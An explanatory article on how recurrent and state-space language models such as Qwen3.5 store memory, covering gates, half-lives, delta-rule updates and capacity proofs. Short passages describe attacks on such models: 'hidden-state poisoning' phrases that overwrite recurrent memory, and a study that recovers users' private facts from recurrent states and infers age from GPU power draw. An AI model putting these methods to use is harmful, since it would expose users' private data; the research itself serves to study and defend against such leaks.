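# Interpreting the memory of recurrent and state-space sequence models

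## What a recurrent state is and how it differs from an attention cache

Recurrent and state-space sequence models are neural networks that process text one piece at a time and store information about earlier text in a fixed-size set of numbers called the recurrent state. Transformers, the other main family of language models, store a separate record for every earlier piece of text in an attention cache. Many current models contain both kinds of memory, so finding out what a model has retained from a conversation requires examining both. The recurrent state is hard to interpret because, unlike the attention cache, its contents are not indexed by position in the text.

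### Next-token prediction and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen group, is a convenient example. Its model card lists 24 layers and a width of 2,048, which means the model represents the current token as a vector of 2,048 numbers, called the residual stream. The vector starts as a learned list of numbers for the token. Each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

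Each layer has two parts, a token mixer and a feed-forward network. The token mixer, which is either attention or a recurrent update, brings in information from earlier in the text. The feed-forward network transforms the current token's vector without access to any other token, so all the information the model has about the preceding text comes through the mixers.

### Two ways of carrying the past

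An attention layer computes three vectors from the residual stream at each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To produce its output at token $t$, it compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to $t$ and averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

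Here $d$ is the length of a key. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change once computed, so software stores them for reuse in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token of the prompt and the reply.

A recurrent layer keeps no list. It holds a state $S$ and replaces it at each token:

$$S_t=f(S_{t-1},x_t),\qquad o_t=g(S_t,x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input from the residual stream and $f$ mixes new content into old, usually under the control of learned gates. The old state is gone after the update. Everything the layer can contribute about the text before token $t$ has to pass through $S_{t-1}$, and if two different texts happened to leave a layer in the same state, that layer would respond identically to the same inputs from then on.

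Servers save work by reusing computation when two requests begin with the same text. A server can cut a KV cache back to an earlier point by dropping the later entries. It can't do this with a recurrent state, so it can resume only from positions where it saved a copy (Wang and Wang, 2026, *FrontierReplay*). An ordinary pass through a prompt leaves only the state after the last token, so researchers who want to watch a state change have to save copies along the way or reconstruct them. Wang and Wang reconstructed them by logging the inputs to the recurrent layers and rerunning only the recurrent updates, and the resulting states matched an uninterrupted run bit for bit. An earlier state and the layer's subsequent inputs are enough to recover a later state exactly, but recovering the text that produced a state is much harder.

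Gated DeltaNet (the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5) and Mamba-2 (another widely used type) apply a short convolution over the last few inputs before the recurrence. They carry the convolution's sliding window from token to token along with the recurrent state, so anyone who copies a state from one run to another has to decide whether to copy the window as well.

The term "hidden state" has two meanings. In the older literature on recurrent networks, it means the recurrent state, but in transformer papers it often means the residual-stream vector at some layer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) follows the transformer usage, calling the vector that enters an attention component a "hidden state" and the memory of the Gated DeltaNet layers a "recurrent state". Security researchers use the older meaning when they speak of "hidden-state poisoning", in which short phrases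 overwrite the recurrent memory of Mamba-based models. Here, "recurrent state" means the numbers that a recurrent layer carries from one token to the next. These numbers stay within that layer, unlike the residual stream, which passes through successive layers at a single token.

### The sizes in Qwen3.5-2B

Qwen3.5-2B is a hybrid model that combines recurrent layers with ordinary attention. Its 24 layers repeat a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, giving 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers.

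Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 16 heads, parallel units with their own state, and each head holds a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers. The total is

$$18\times 16\times 128\times 128 = 4{,}718{,}592$$

numbers, whether the text is ten tokens long or a quarter of a million.

The attention layers have eight query heads but only two key-value heads, which the query heads share, and the cache depends on the latter. Each key-value head stores a key of 256 numbers and a value of 256 numbers. Every token therefore adds

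$$6\times 2\times 2\times 256 = 6{,}144$$

numbers to the cache. Dividing the first figure by the second gives exactly 768. The two memories are equal in size at 768 tokens, which is a page or two of English, and from the next token on the KV cache is larger.

| Tokens in the text | Numbers in the recurrent state | Numbers in the KV cache | Cache ÷ state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,718,592 | 614,400 | 0.13 |
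| 768 | 4,718,592 | 4,718,592 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 4,718,592 | 61,440,000 | 13 |
| 262,144 | 4,718,592 | 1,610,612,736 | 341 |

The last row shows the longest text the model accepts without modification. At that length, the state has 18 numbers per token, compared with 6,144 in the cache. If all 24 layers used attention with the same heads, the cache would be four times as large, and this memory saving makes hybrids attractive. The Qwen Team's stated reason for keeping a fixed-size state is that memory traffic is the main bottleneck in generating text.

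The crossover probably comes later when measured in bytes, because software often stores the state at higher precision than the cache. Wang and Wang measured 49.1 MiB for one saved state of Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen's model card lists 24 recurrent layers with 32 state matrices each, so the matrices hold 12,582,912 numbers in total. At four bytes per number they take 48 MiB, and the convolution window plausibly accounts for the rest. If the 2B model's state also takes four bytes per number and its cache takes two, the crossover moves from 768 tokens to 1,536.

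The convolution window adds little memory by comparison. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, gives its width in Qwen3.5 as four tokens. The model therefore has to keep three earlier inputs in memory, which adds roughly 330,000 numbers to the 2B model's 4.7 million.

### From simple recurrent networks to hybrids

The simple recurrent networks of around 1990 kept one vector and recomputed it at every step from its old value and the new input. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs, 1997) and the simpler gated recurrent units (GRUs, 2014) added gates, which are learned multipliers that control how much of the old state remains and how much new content enters.

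Transformers displaced these networks in language modelling after 2017, and recurrent designs later returned by two routes. One began with S4 (2021), a state-space model whose layers update their state by a linear recurrence with the same parameters at every token. Mamba (2023) made such models selective by letting the current input set those parameters. The other route started from attention. In 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues showed that attention without its softmax (the exponential weighting in the formula above) can run as a recurrence over a matrix of summed key-value products. Gated DeltaNet descends from this method, called linear attention. The two routes have largely merged. Wang and Wang, for example, write Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet in the same notation of keys, values and a decaying matrix.

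Most of the prominent recent models of this kind are hybrids, since a state of fixed size limits exact recall. They differ in how they arrange the parts:

- Qwen3.5 alternates three Gated DeltaNet layers with one attention layer.
- NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 interleaves Mamba-2 layers with attention.
- IBM's Granite 4.0, as Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, describe it, is mostly Mamba-2 with a small number of attention layers.
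- Falcon-H1 runs Mamba-2 heads and attention heads in parallel inside each block.
- Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses Kimi Delta Attention, a version of Gated DeltaNet in which, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out, different dimensions of the memory decay at different rates.

Two of these model families now have newer versions. Moonshot scaled Kimi Linear up from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters as Kimi K3 and released its weights in July 2026. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 recurrent layers among its 93. Its November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 and changes only the attention layers. Alibaba followed Qwen3.5 with Qwen3.8 and then, on 4 December 2026, released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B. The technology outlet IT之家, in *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*, reports that this model is built on a new architecture. Constantin (2026),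 in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, had already identified that architecture as the one in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which keeps the three-to-one pattern. Newer and much larger models thus still use the kind of memory that Qwen3.5 has.

The Qwen Team compared three 28-layer models under the same evaluation. The first used full attention in every layer. The second used full attention in a quarter of its layers and attention over only the last 128 tokens in the rest. The third replaced that local attention with Gated DeltaNet, which is recurrent. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8% across nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for full attention and 51.2% for the local-attention hybrid. The team cautions that these results do not isolate which component causes each improvement. The comparison also included no purely recurrent model, so it cannot show how much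 the hybrid's performance depends on its remaining attention layers.

### Why a state entry does not point to a token

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model still carries a password that appeared at token 40. In an attention layer, the obvious place to start is the key and value stored for that token. A recurrent layer has no such place, because its update for token 40 changed many entries of each state matrix, and every later token changed them again.

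A single entry of the state matrix doesn't show how much each token contributed to it. If one token adds 3 and another adds −1, the entry holds 2, the same value it would hold if they had added 5 and −3. Each token leaves a pattern across the whole matrix, and these patterns are easier to separate than contributions to a single entry, but the patterns of thousands of tokens are added together in the same 16,384 numbers.

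Each entry in an attention cache has a known position, but its content can also reflect earlier tokens. In Qwen3.5-2B, three recurrent layers come before the first attention layer, so the residual stream already contains information from earlier text when that layer computes its keys and values. The known positions still make the cache easier to read. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, cite a demonstration that someone with the KV cache of a single layer can recover the user's prompt, because the entries correspond one by one to the input tokens.

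A server can evict a given token's entry from an attention cache, but a recurrent state has no corresponding entry to remove. Fu and colleagues point out that removing a fact from the visible prompt does not by itself remove its contribution to a state still in use.

### Encoded, used and readable

"What does the model remember?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

A state *encodes* a fact if different versions of the fact reliably produce different states, so that someone with full access to the state and a good enough decoder could tell which version occurred. The model *uses* the fact if changing only the part of the state that carries it changes the model's later behavior. The fact is *readable* to an observer if their access and tools are enough to extract it.

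A state can contain information that the model does not use or that an observer cannot read. It might encode a user's age, because word choice varies with age, even if no later answer depends on it. The model might also use information in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect. An observer who sees only a few of the state's numbers, or only the chip's power draw, may miss information that the state contains. Whether a fact can be read depends on the observer, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the state does not contain it.

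Fu and colleagues ran separate experiments for these questions. To find out what a state encodes, they trained classifiers on a small, noisy selection of its numbers, using conversations whose private facts they knew, and tested them on people absent from the training data. They counted a success only when the classifier beat a baseline that saw only the training labels. To find out what the model uses, they took pairs of conversations that differed in one private rule and moved the recurrent state from one to the other just before the next user message, but left the attention cache unchanged. They then measured how far the model's preference shifted between the two answers. To find out what a restricted observer could learn, they recorded the power consumption of a whole graphics processor from an ordinary account and tried to infer the user's age. All three experiments found an effect.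 The team built the private histories themselves or drew them from a synthetic corpus, and they attacked only their own workloads, so the study shows that such leaks are possible but provides little evidence of how often they happen in commercial services.

The field's main tools also provide different kinds of evidence. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the user's age, from a model's internal numbers. It gives evidence about what those numbers encode, but it can succeed on information that the model never uses. A lens maps an internal vector to scores over the vocabulary, so that a person can read it as words. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from another run and checks whether the output changes, which directly tests whether the model uses that value. Moving a recurrent state between conversations is one form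 of patching. Steering changes internal values along a chosen direction to alter the model's behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the model is sensitive to that direction, though its state may never move that way when it processes ordinary text.

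## How gates and update rules decide what is kept

A recurrent layer's update rule determines how much of each earlier token can remain in its state. Most current rules are simple enough that anyone with the gate values can calculate this directly. Older recurrent networks are harder to analyse. They were also hard to train, which is largely why designers added gates.

### Simple recurrent networks and the vanishing gradient

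A simple recurrent network keeps a vector $h$ and updates it with

$$h_t = W\sigma(h_{t-1}) + Ux_t + b$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $W$, $U$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squashes each number into a limited range. Suppose the state at step $k$ had been slightly different. The difference at a later step $t$ is the original difference multiplied by one matrix for every step in between, with later steps on the left:

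$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}=\prod_{i=k+1}^{t} W\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(h_{i-1})\big)$$

If the state is a single number and there is no squashing function, each factor is the same weight $w$ and the product over $n$ steps is $w^n$. After 50 steps, a weight of 0.9 leaves about 0.5% of the difference, while a weight of 1.1 multiplies it by 117.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a general version of the shrinking case. Let $\gamma$ be the steepest slope of $\sigma$, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. If the norm of $W$ (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) is below $1/\gamma$, the product shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

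Training runs through the same product in reverse. If an error at step $t$ comes from information that the network failed to keep at step $k$, gradient descent has to carry the error back through all the factors to correct it. If the factors multiply to nearly zero, the weights barely change, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. Factors that are too large make the gradient explode, and Pascanu and colleagues deal with that by capping the gradient's length.

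A state can retain information about its past even when the derivative vanishes. Pascanu and colleagues discuss a network with one unit and a recurrent weight of 5, which for some biases has two stable resting values. The state settles at one or the other depending on where it starts, so the network stores one bit about its past. The derivative still goes to zero, because a small change to the starting point usually doesn't change which value the state settles at.

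One early remedy was to make some units change slowly. Mikolov, Joulin and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this by keeping part of $W$ close to the identity matrix, which copies the old state. Their language-modelling results were similar to those of the more complex LSTM.

### The LSTM's cell and forget gate

The LSTM adds a separate vector $c$, the cell, and protects it from the repeated multiplication by $W$. In its now standard form, the update is

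$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot\tanh(W_cx_t+U_ch_{t-1}+b_c),\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, and the network computes each of them from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. For example, $f_t=\mathrm{sigmoid}(W_fx_t+U_fh_{t-1}+b_f)$.

*A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes the LSTM's central feature as a recurrent connection with a fixed weight of one. A value carried by this connection stays the same size, however many steps pass. In 1999, Gers and colleagues added the forget gate, which replaces this fixed weight with a learned multiplier so that the network can also clear a cell.

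Content written at step $k$ remains in the cell at step $t$, multiplied by $f_{k+1}f_{k+2}\cdots f_t$. This product covers only the direct path. Old content can also change the state indirectly, because it affects $h$, which helps set the later gates. If the output gate $o_t$ is near zero, the cell can hold a fact that barely affects $h_t$ until the gate opens, so examining only $h_t$ can miss it.

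### Half-lives and forgetting times

If a gate has a constant value $a$, a fraction $a^n$ of the old content remains after $n$ steps. The half-life is the number of steps that leaves one half:

$$n_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln a}$$

| Decay per step | Half-life in steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
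| 0.999 | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 99% | 90% |

The last three rows would nearly overlap on a chart of gate values from 0 to 1, although their half-lives differ a hundredfold. Researchers therefore usually compare half-lives or the logarithms of the gates.

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derived gates from a requirement about time. Inserting a fixed number of blanks between all the inputs can make a task impossible for an ordinary recurrent network to learn, even though the blanks carry no information. They asked for a class of networks that could handle a stretched input as well as the original, and arrived at

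$$h_t=g_t\tanh(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}+b)+(1-g_t)h_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the speed of the network's internal clock at step $t$, and $1/g_t$ is roughly the number of steps for which the network retains information. If $g_t = 0.01$, it retains information for about 100 steps. In an LSTM, the forget gate $f_t$ corresponds to $1-g_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ to $g_t$.

The test task was deliberately easy. Networks had to output the previous character of a random string, and the only added difficulty came from repeating or padding every character. When every character was stretched by the same amount, 64-unit networks reached zero loss if each unit had a gate, even a constant one.

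The derivation also suggests how to initialise the forget-gate biases. If the inputs to a forget gate average out to zero, a bias of $\ln(T-1)$ puts the gate near $1-1/T$, which gives a forgetting time of about $T$ steps. The usual biases of 1 and 2 correspond to forgetting times of only 3.7 and 8.4 steps, whereas 1,000 steps requires a bias of about 6.9. Tallec and Ollivier sampled the biases to cover a range of forgetting times up to the longest dependency they expected, and set the input-gate biases to the negatives of these values. LSTMs initialised this way did far better than standard ones at copying over gaps of 500 and 2,000 steps and at adding two marked numbers in long sequences. The architecture was the same, so an LSTM that fails to remember may simply have started training with forget-gate biases that were too low. A 2026 thesis, *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer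 Learning*, addresses the related problem of changing a network's time scale after training.

### HiPPO and S4: storing the past as a curve

HiPPO (2020) has a state whose contents have a known meaning before any training. It treats the past input as a curve and stores the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to it. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, write the value of the input $\tau$ units of time ago as

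$$f(t-\tau)\approx\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}s_n(t)\,P_n(\tau)$$

The $P_n$ are fixed polynomials and the $N$ coefficients $s_n$ are the state. If the approximation covers a recent window and weights all of it equally, $s_0$ tracks the input's average over the window, $s_1$ tracks its overall slope, and later coefficients add finer variation. The coefficients are enough to reconstruct the approximate past, without detail too fine for $N$ polynomials to represent.

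The coefficients do not have to be refitted from scratch at every moment, because they obey a linear equation:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=As+bf(t)$$

The choice of polynomials and weighting function determines the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. The weighting function specifies how much accuracy matters at each distance into the past. Equal weighting over a window gives equal precision inside it and ignores everything older, while exponential weighting makes precision decline gradually for older inputs.

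S4 put equations of this kind inside a neural network. In discrete steps, its state follows

$$s_t=\bar A s_{t-1}+\bar B x_t=\bar Bx_t+\bar A\bar Bx_{t-1}+\bar A^2\bar Bx_{t-2}+\cdots$$

The expanded form is a convolution, which hardware can compute for all positions at once during training. State-space models in this line start from the HiPPO matrix, but training can move the parameters away from it, after which a coefficient no longer has a guaranteed meaning. Goffinet and colleagues describe the states of such networks as opaque summaries.

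The expansion also shows S4's main limitation, which is that the factor on an old input, $\bar A^n\bar B$, depends only on the input's age $n$. An S4 layer therefore can't keep a name and drop the filler word next to it, except to the extent that earlier layers have made the two words' inputs different.

### Mamba's step size

Mamba removes this limitation by computing the length of the time step from the current input. For one entry of the state, with rate $A<0$,

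$$s_t=e^{\Delta_tA}s_{t-1}+\Delta_tB_tx_t$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the step size and $B_t$, which also depends on the input, determines how the input enters the state. Take $A=-1$. A step of 0.01 keeps $e^{-0.01}$, or 99%, of the old content and multiplies the new content by 0.01. A step of 1 keeps $e^{-1}$, or 37%, and writes the new content at full strength. With a small step, the layer almost ignores the token. A large step makes room for the token at the expense of everything before it.

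In Mamba, step sizes add up in the exponent of the decay factor, so a hundred tokens with a step of 0.01 reduce old content by the same factor as one token with a step of 1. How much of a token's content remains therefore depends on the sum of the step sizes since that token, and it can differ greatly between two tokens equally far back in different texts. Entries of the state can also decay at different rates. At a step of 0.01, an entry with $A=-10$ keeps 90% of its content, while one with $A=-1$ keeps 99%.

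Goffinet and colleagues built a version of this mechanism that keeps the HiPPO polynomials readable. Their Salience HiPPO multiplies the whole equation by a positive number $g(t)$ that a small network computes from the current input and a summary of the state:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=g(t)\,[As+bf(t)]$$

This speeds up or slows down the state's clock, much as Tallec and Ollivier's gates do. The weight of a past moment depends on $g$ at that moment and on the total of $g$ since then, so a researcher can plot which parts of the past the state represents well.

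The test input mixed informative tokens with distractors, and the model then had to reproduce only the informative ones in order. In the example episode, $g$ stayed low for distractors and rose sharply for informative tokens, and the plotted weighting concentrated on the right stretches of the input. The paper's four other designs add explicit interactions between past inputs, key-value storage, several time scales at once, and memories shaped by forecasting. All the demonstrations use synthetic sequences, so they don't show how much performance a language model would lose by adopting such a readable state.

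### Matrix states in one notation

Linear attention and the layers derived from it store a matrix $S$ with one row for each entry of a key and one column for each entry of a value. To write a key $k$ and its value $v$, the layer adds to $S$ the outer product $kv^\top$, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $k_av_b$. To read with a query $q$, it computes $o=S^\top q$. If $S$ contains a single pair, the output is $(q\cdot k)\,v$, the stored value scaled by how well the query matches the key.

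Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, put the main designs into a common notation:

| Layer | Update |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_t=S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ |
| Mamba-2 | $S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ |
| DeltaNet | $S_t=(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t=\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $S_t=(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)D_tS_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ |

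Plain linear attention never removes anything. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FG²-GDN* that its stored numbers can grow without limit as the text gets longer, and that the stored key-value pairs increasingly interfere with one another. Mamba-2 multiplies the whole matrix by a decay $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before each write, which it computes from the input. Retentive networks instead use fixed decays with different time scales (*One Token, Many Lessons*, 2026).

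DeltaNet's rule is easier to follow in another form:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$$

A DeltaNet layer looks up what its state currently returns for the new key $k_t$, subtracts that from the new value $v_t$, and writes the difference to the state, scaled by a write strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. If $\beta_t$ is 1, the updated state returns exactly $v_t$ for $k_t$, and if it is 0, the state doesn't change. This update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert S^\top k_t-v_t\rVert^2$, so the layer in effect trains a small linear model on the text it is processing.

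This works only if the keys have length one. Along the direction of the new key, the update multiplies old content by $1-\beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2$, which stays between 0 and 1 for a unit key. *ATMA* (2026) reports that the recurrence diverged when the squared length of each key equaled its number of entries. For a key with 128 entries and a write strength $\beta_t$ of 0.5, the multiplier would be −63.

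Gated DeltaNet combines decay, which lowers everything in a head at the same rate, with the delta rule, which corrects what the state returns for one key. Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single decay with $D_t$, a diagonal matrix that holds a separate decay for each row of the state. A 128-row head, the size used in Qwen3.5-2B, would have 128 decays per token instead of one. Decay and delta correction both erase older content to make room for newer content, and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) identifies both as sources of a bias towards recent text.

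### An example with two overlapping keys

Suppose a layer stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap. Since the values are single numbers, the state is a column of two numbers.

Additive writing produces the state $1\times(1,0)+2\times(0.6,0.8)=(2.2,\,1.6)$. Reading with the first key gives 2.2, and reading with the second gives $0.6\times2.2+0.8\times1.6=2.6$. Each result is the value stored under that key plus 0.6 times the other value.

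With the delta rule at full strength, the state after the first write is (1, 0). It already returns 0.6 for the second key, so the layer writes only the missing 1.4 and the state becomes $(1,0)+1.4\times(0.6,0.8)=(1.84,\,1.12)$. The second key now returns exactly 2, but the first returns 1.84.

| Update rule | Final state | Read with (1, 0) | Read with (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | | 1 | 2 |
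| Additive | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Additive, decay 0.9 | (2.1, 1.6) | 2.1 | 2.54 |
| Delta, full strength | (1.84, 1.12) | 1.84 | 2.0 |
| Delta, full strength, decay 0.9 | (1.776, 1.168) | 1.78 | 2.0 |

The delta rule retrieves the newest value exactly but leaves the older one distorted. Decay slightly improves the older value here, but only because that value would otherwise be too high. If the keys were perpendicular, additive writing would retrieve both values correctly, and decay would only make the older one less accurate.

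The state is large enough for both items, since the numbers (1, 1.75) would return 1 for the first key and 2 for the second. The delta rule misses this solution because it makes only one correction per token and doesn't correct the first pair again after writing the second. Writing both pairs a second time would bring the answer for the first key down from 1.84 to 1.30, and more repetitions would bring it closer to 1. A wrong answer from a recurrent layer is therefore weak evidence that the state was full.

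### Each token's weight in the present state

All the matrix rules above fit the form $S_t=A_tS_{t-1}+B_t$, as Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, write it for the delta-rule layers. $A_t$ determines what happens to old content and $B_t$ is the new write. Substituting the rule into itself repeatedly, from an empty state, gives

$$S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{i+1}\big)B_i$$

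Each token's write survives as $B_i$ multiplied by every later transition. In plain linear attention, every transition is the identity, so each write keeps its full weight. In Mamba-2, the product is a single number, $\alpha_t\alpha_{t-1}\cdots\alpha_{i+1}$, and the output is

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(\alpha_t\cdots\alpha_{i+1})(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

This has the same form as attention without the softmax, so researchers can compute an implicit attention matrix for a recurrent layer. If the four tokens after a write have decays of 0.99, 0.99, 0.2 and 0.99, the write's weight is 0.19, and almost all of the loss comes from the third token. Later gates cannot restore the lost weight because decays never exceed one. In Kimi Delta Attention, each row has its own product of decays, although the delta corrections mix the rows between decays.

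Under the delta rule, a write can change the direction of a stored item as well as its size. In the example, the first item began as (1, 0), and the second write multiplied it by $I-k_2k_2^\top$, which turned it into (0.64, −0.48). The second write also added its own item, (1.2, 1.6), for a total of (1.84, 1.12). Reading with the first key therefore returns 1.84, of which 0.64 comes from the first item and 1.2 is interference from the second. Reading with the second key gets nothing from the first item, since $0.6\times0.64-0.8\times0.48=0$. The delta rule removed 36% of the first item from the first key's readout, but an observer who saw only 1.84 could easily conclude that the item had grown stronger.

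The unrolled sum is exact for these layers because their keys, values and gates depend on the layer's inputs and never on $S$. An LSTM can't be decomposed this way because its gates depend on its earlier output. Even in the newer designs, the decomposition covers only one layer at a time. Replacing an early word also changes the residual stream at later tokens, which changes the keys and gates that higher layers compute there.

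### What Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet-2 change

Mamba-3 keeps Mamba-2's scalar decay but changes the write. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' notation, its basic form is

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+(1-\lambda_t)\Delta_t\alpha_t\,\tilde k_{t-1}v_{t-1}^\top+\lambda_t\Delta_t\,\tilde k_tv_t^\top$$

so each step writes a mixture of the current pair and the previous one. If $\lambda_t=1$, the previous pair drops out and what remains is an ordinary write scaled by the step size. The tildes mark keys that the layer has rotated by an amount that accumulates over the text and depends on its content. How well an old key matches a query therefore depends on the tokens in between, and the decay alone no longer describes what has happened to it. A further variant writes several key-value products per token. Mamba-3 never subtracts what the state already returns, so overlapping keys still interfere as they do under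 additive writing.

Gated DeltaNet-2 keeps the delta rule and splits its write strength in two. In Kimi Delta Attention, $\beta_t$ controls both how much old content the layer erases and how much of the new value it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 uses an erase gate $b_t$ with one number for each entry of the key and a write gate $w_t$ with one for each entry of the value:

$$S_t=\big(I-k_t(b_t\odot k_t)^\top\big)D_tS_{t-1}+k_t(w_t\odot v_t)^\top$$

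If every entry of both gates equals $\beta_t$, the update reduces to Kimi Delta Attention. In the two-key example, the first item lies entirely in the first coordinate, so an erase gate of (0, 1) would prevent any subtraction at the second write, and the layer would store the pair additively. Because write strength and erasure can differ at the same token, a researcher who logs a single gate per head captures only part of what controls the update.

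Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and report that their design performed best overall among the recurrent designs they compared, including Mamba-3. Sun and colleagues' experiments give less clear evidence that finer gates help. They gave Kimi Delta Attention a separate write strength for each channel, and at 1.3 billion parameters its average on seven commonsense and language tests rose from 53.2 to 54.0. A more flexible variant, which scales keys and values separately, scored 53.4. They trained each configuration only once, so differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

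### Gate values in trained models

The equations show what a given gate value does to the memory, but only measurement can show which values a trained model produces on ordinary text. A Gated DeltaNet head could keep its decay at 0.9999 and retain information across whole documents, or keep it at 0.5 and lose nearly everything within ten tokens.

In *GateSight*, Li, Lou and Li (2026) recorded the gates of Qwen3.8-27B, which has 2,304 recurrent heads, on documents of roughly a thousand tokens. They averaged the logarithm of each head's decay over a document and converted the average to a half-life. The median half-life was about 24 tokens, or a decay of 0.97 per token. Only 293 heads (13%) had a half-life of 1,000 tokens or more. After a thousand tokens, the median head would retain less than one part in a trillion of a write, so a minority of heads must hold whatever this model's recurrent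 layers carry over long distances.

These time scales depend mostly on the head and little on the text. Rankings of heads by half-life correlated at 0.99 or higher between random pairs of documents, and Li and colleagues could predict most of the order from the weights alone. Yao and colleagues found similar stability across encyclopedia text, web text and programming problems in both Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi Linear. Researchers looking for long-lived content can therefore identify the slow heads once and reuse the list.

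The division into slow and fast heads arises in training. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a network with 15 memory heads of identical design. After training, six of them held content for only 1 to 3 tokens, and the other nine held it for 5 to 322. The paper measures the time until 1/e, or 37%, of the content remains. If the decay is exponential, the longest time corresponds to a half-life of about 223 tokens.

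An average half-life can also mislead. A head that keeps everything for 99 tokens and then drops 99% of its content at a paragraph break has an average half-life of 15 tokens, the same as a head with a steady decay of 0.955 per token. Yet the first head remembers everything within each paragraph, while the second has lost nearly all of a paragraph's first sentence by the end. To tell them apart, a researcher has to multiply the actual gates between two tokens. Li and colleagues' longest half-lives are also partly extrapolated, since they exceed the length of most of the documents.

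Gate values also don't show how much the delta rule erases. Yao and colleagues measured this effect with recorded keys, values and gates from 32 heads of Qwen3.8-27B. They added the error from rounding the state once to six bits per number, then ran the next 7,936 updates. In a second run, they computed each delta correction from an error-free copy of the state, so that only decay could reduce the error. The total squared error in the outputs was 27 times as large in the second run. The delta rule acts on stored content and rounding errors through the same matrices, so a half-life calculated from decay alone can greatly overstate how long content in these heads affects the output.

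## What proofs show about the limits of a fixed-size state

A proof can cover every model of a given design, whatever its weights, while measured gate values describe only one trained model. A proof can therefore show, before any training, that the design cannot perform a task. The main proofs about recurrent models concern how much a fixed-size state can store and which changes to that state a layer can compute.

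### The copying bound

The simplest result comes from Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*. They consider any machine whose state has finitely many possible values and which, at each token, updates that state and chooses its output based on it. They put no limit on the number of weights or the computation per token, so the definition includes LSTMs, Mamba and DeltaNet. The machine reads a random string of $L$ tokens, followed by a marker, and must then repeat the string.

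After the marker, the machine receives no further outside input. It picks a token, feeds that token back in and picks the next, so its state at the marker determines the whole reply. With $b$ bits of state it has at most $2^b$ states, and therefore at most $2^b$ different replies. A vocabulary of $D$ tokens allows $D^L$ strings, and each needs its own reply, so

$$P(\text{exact copy})\le\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

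A three-bit state has eight possible values, so a model with that state can copy at most half of the 16 four-bit strings. Each additional bit in the string halves that fraction. The bound assumes uniformly random strings, which are the hardest case. If only $M$ different texts could occur, $\log_2 M$ bits would be enough to tell them apart.

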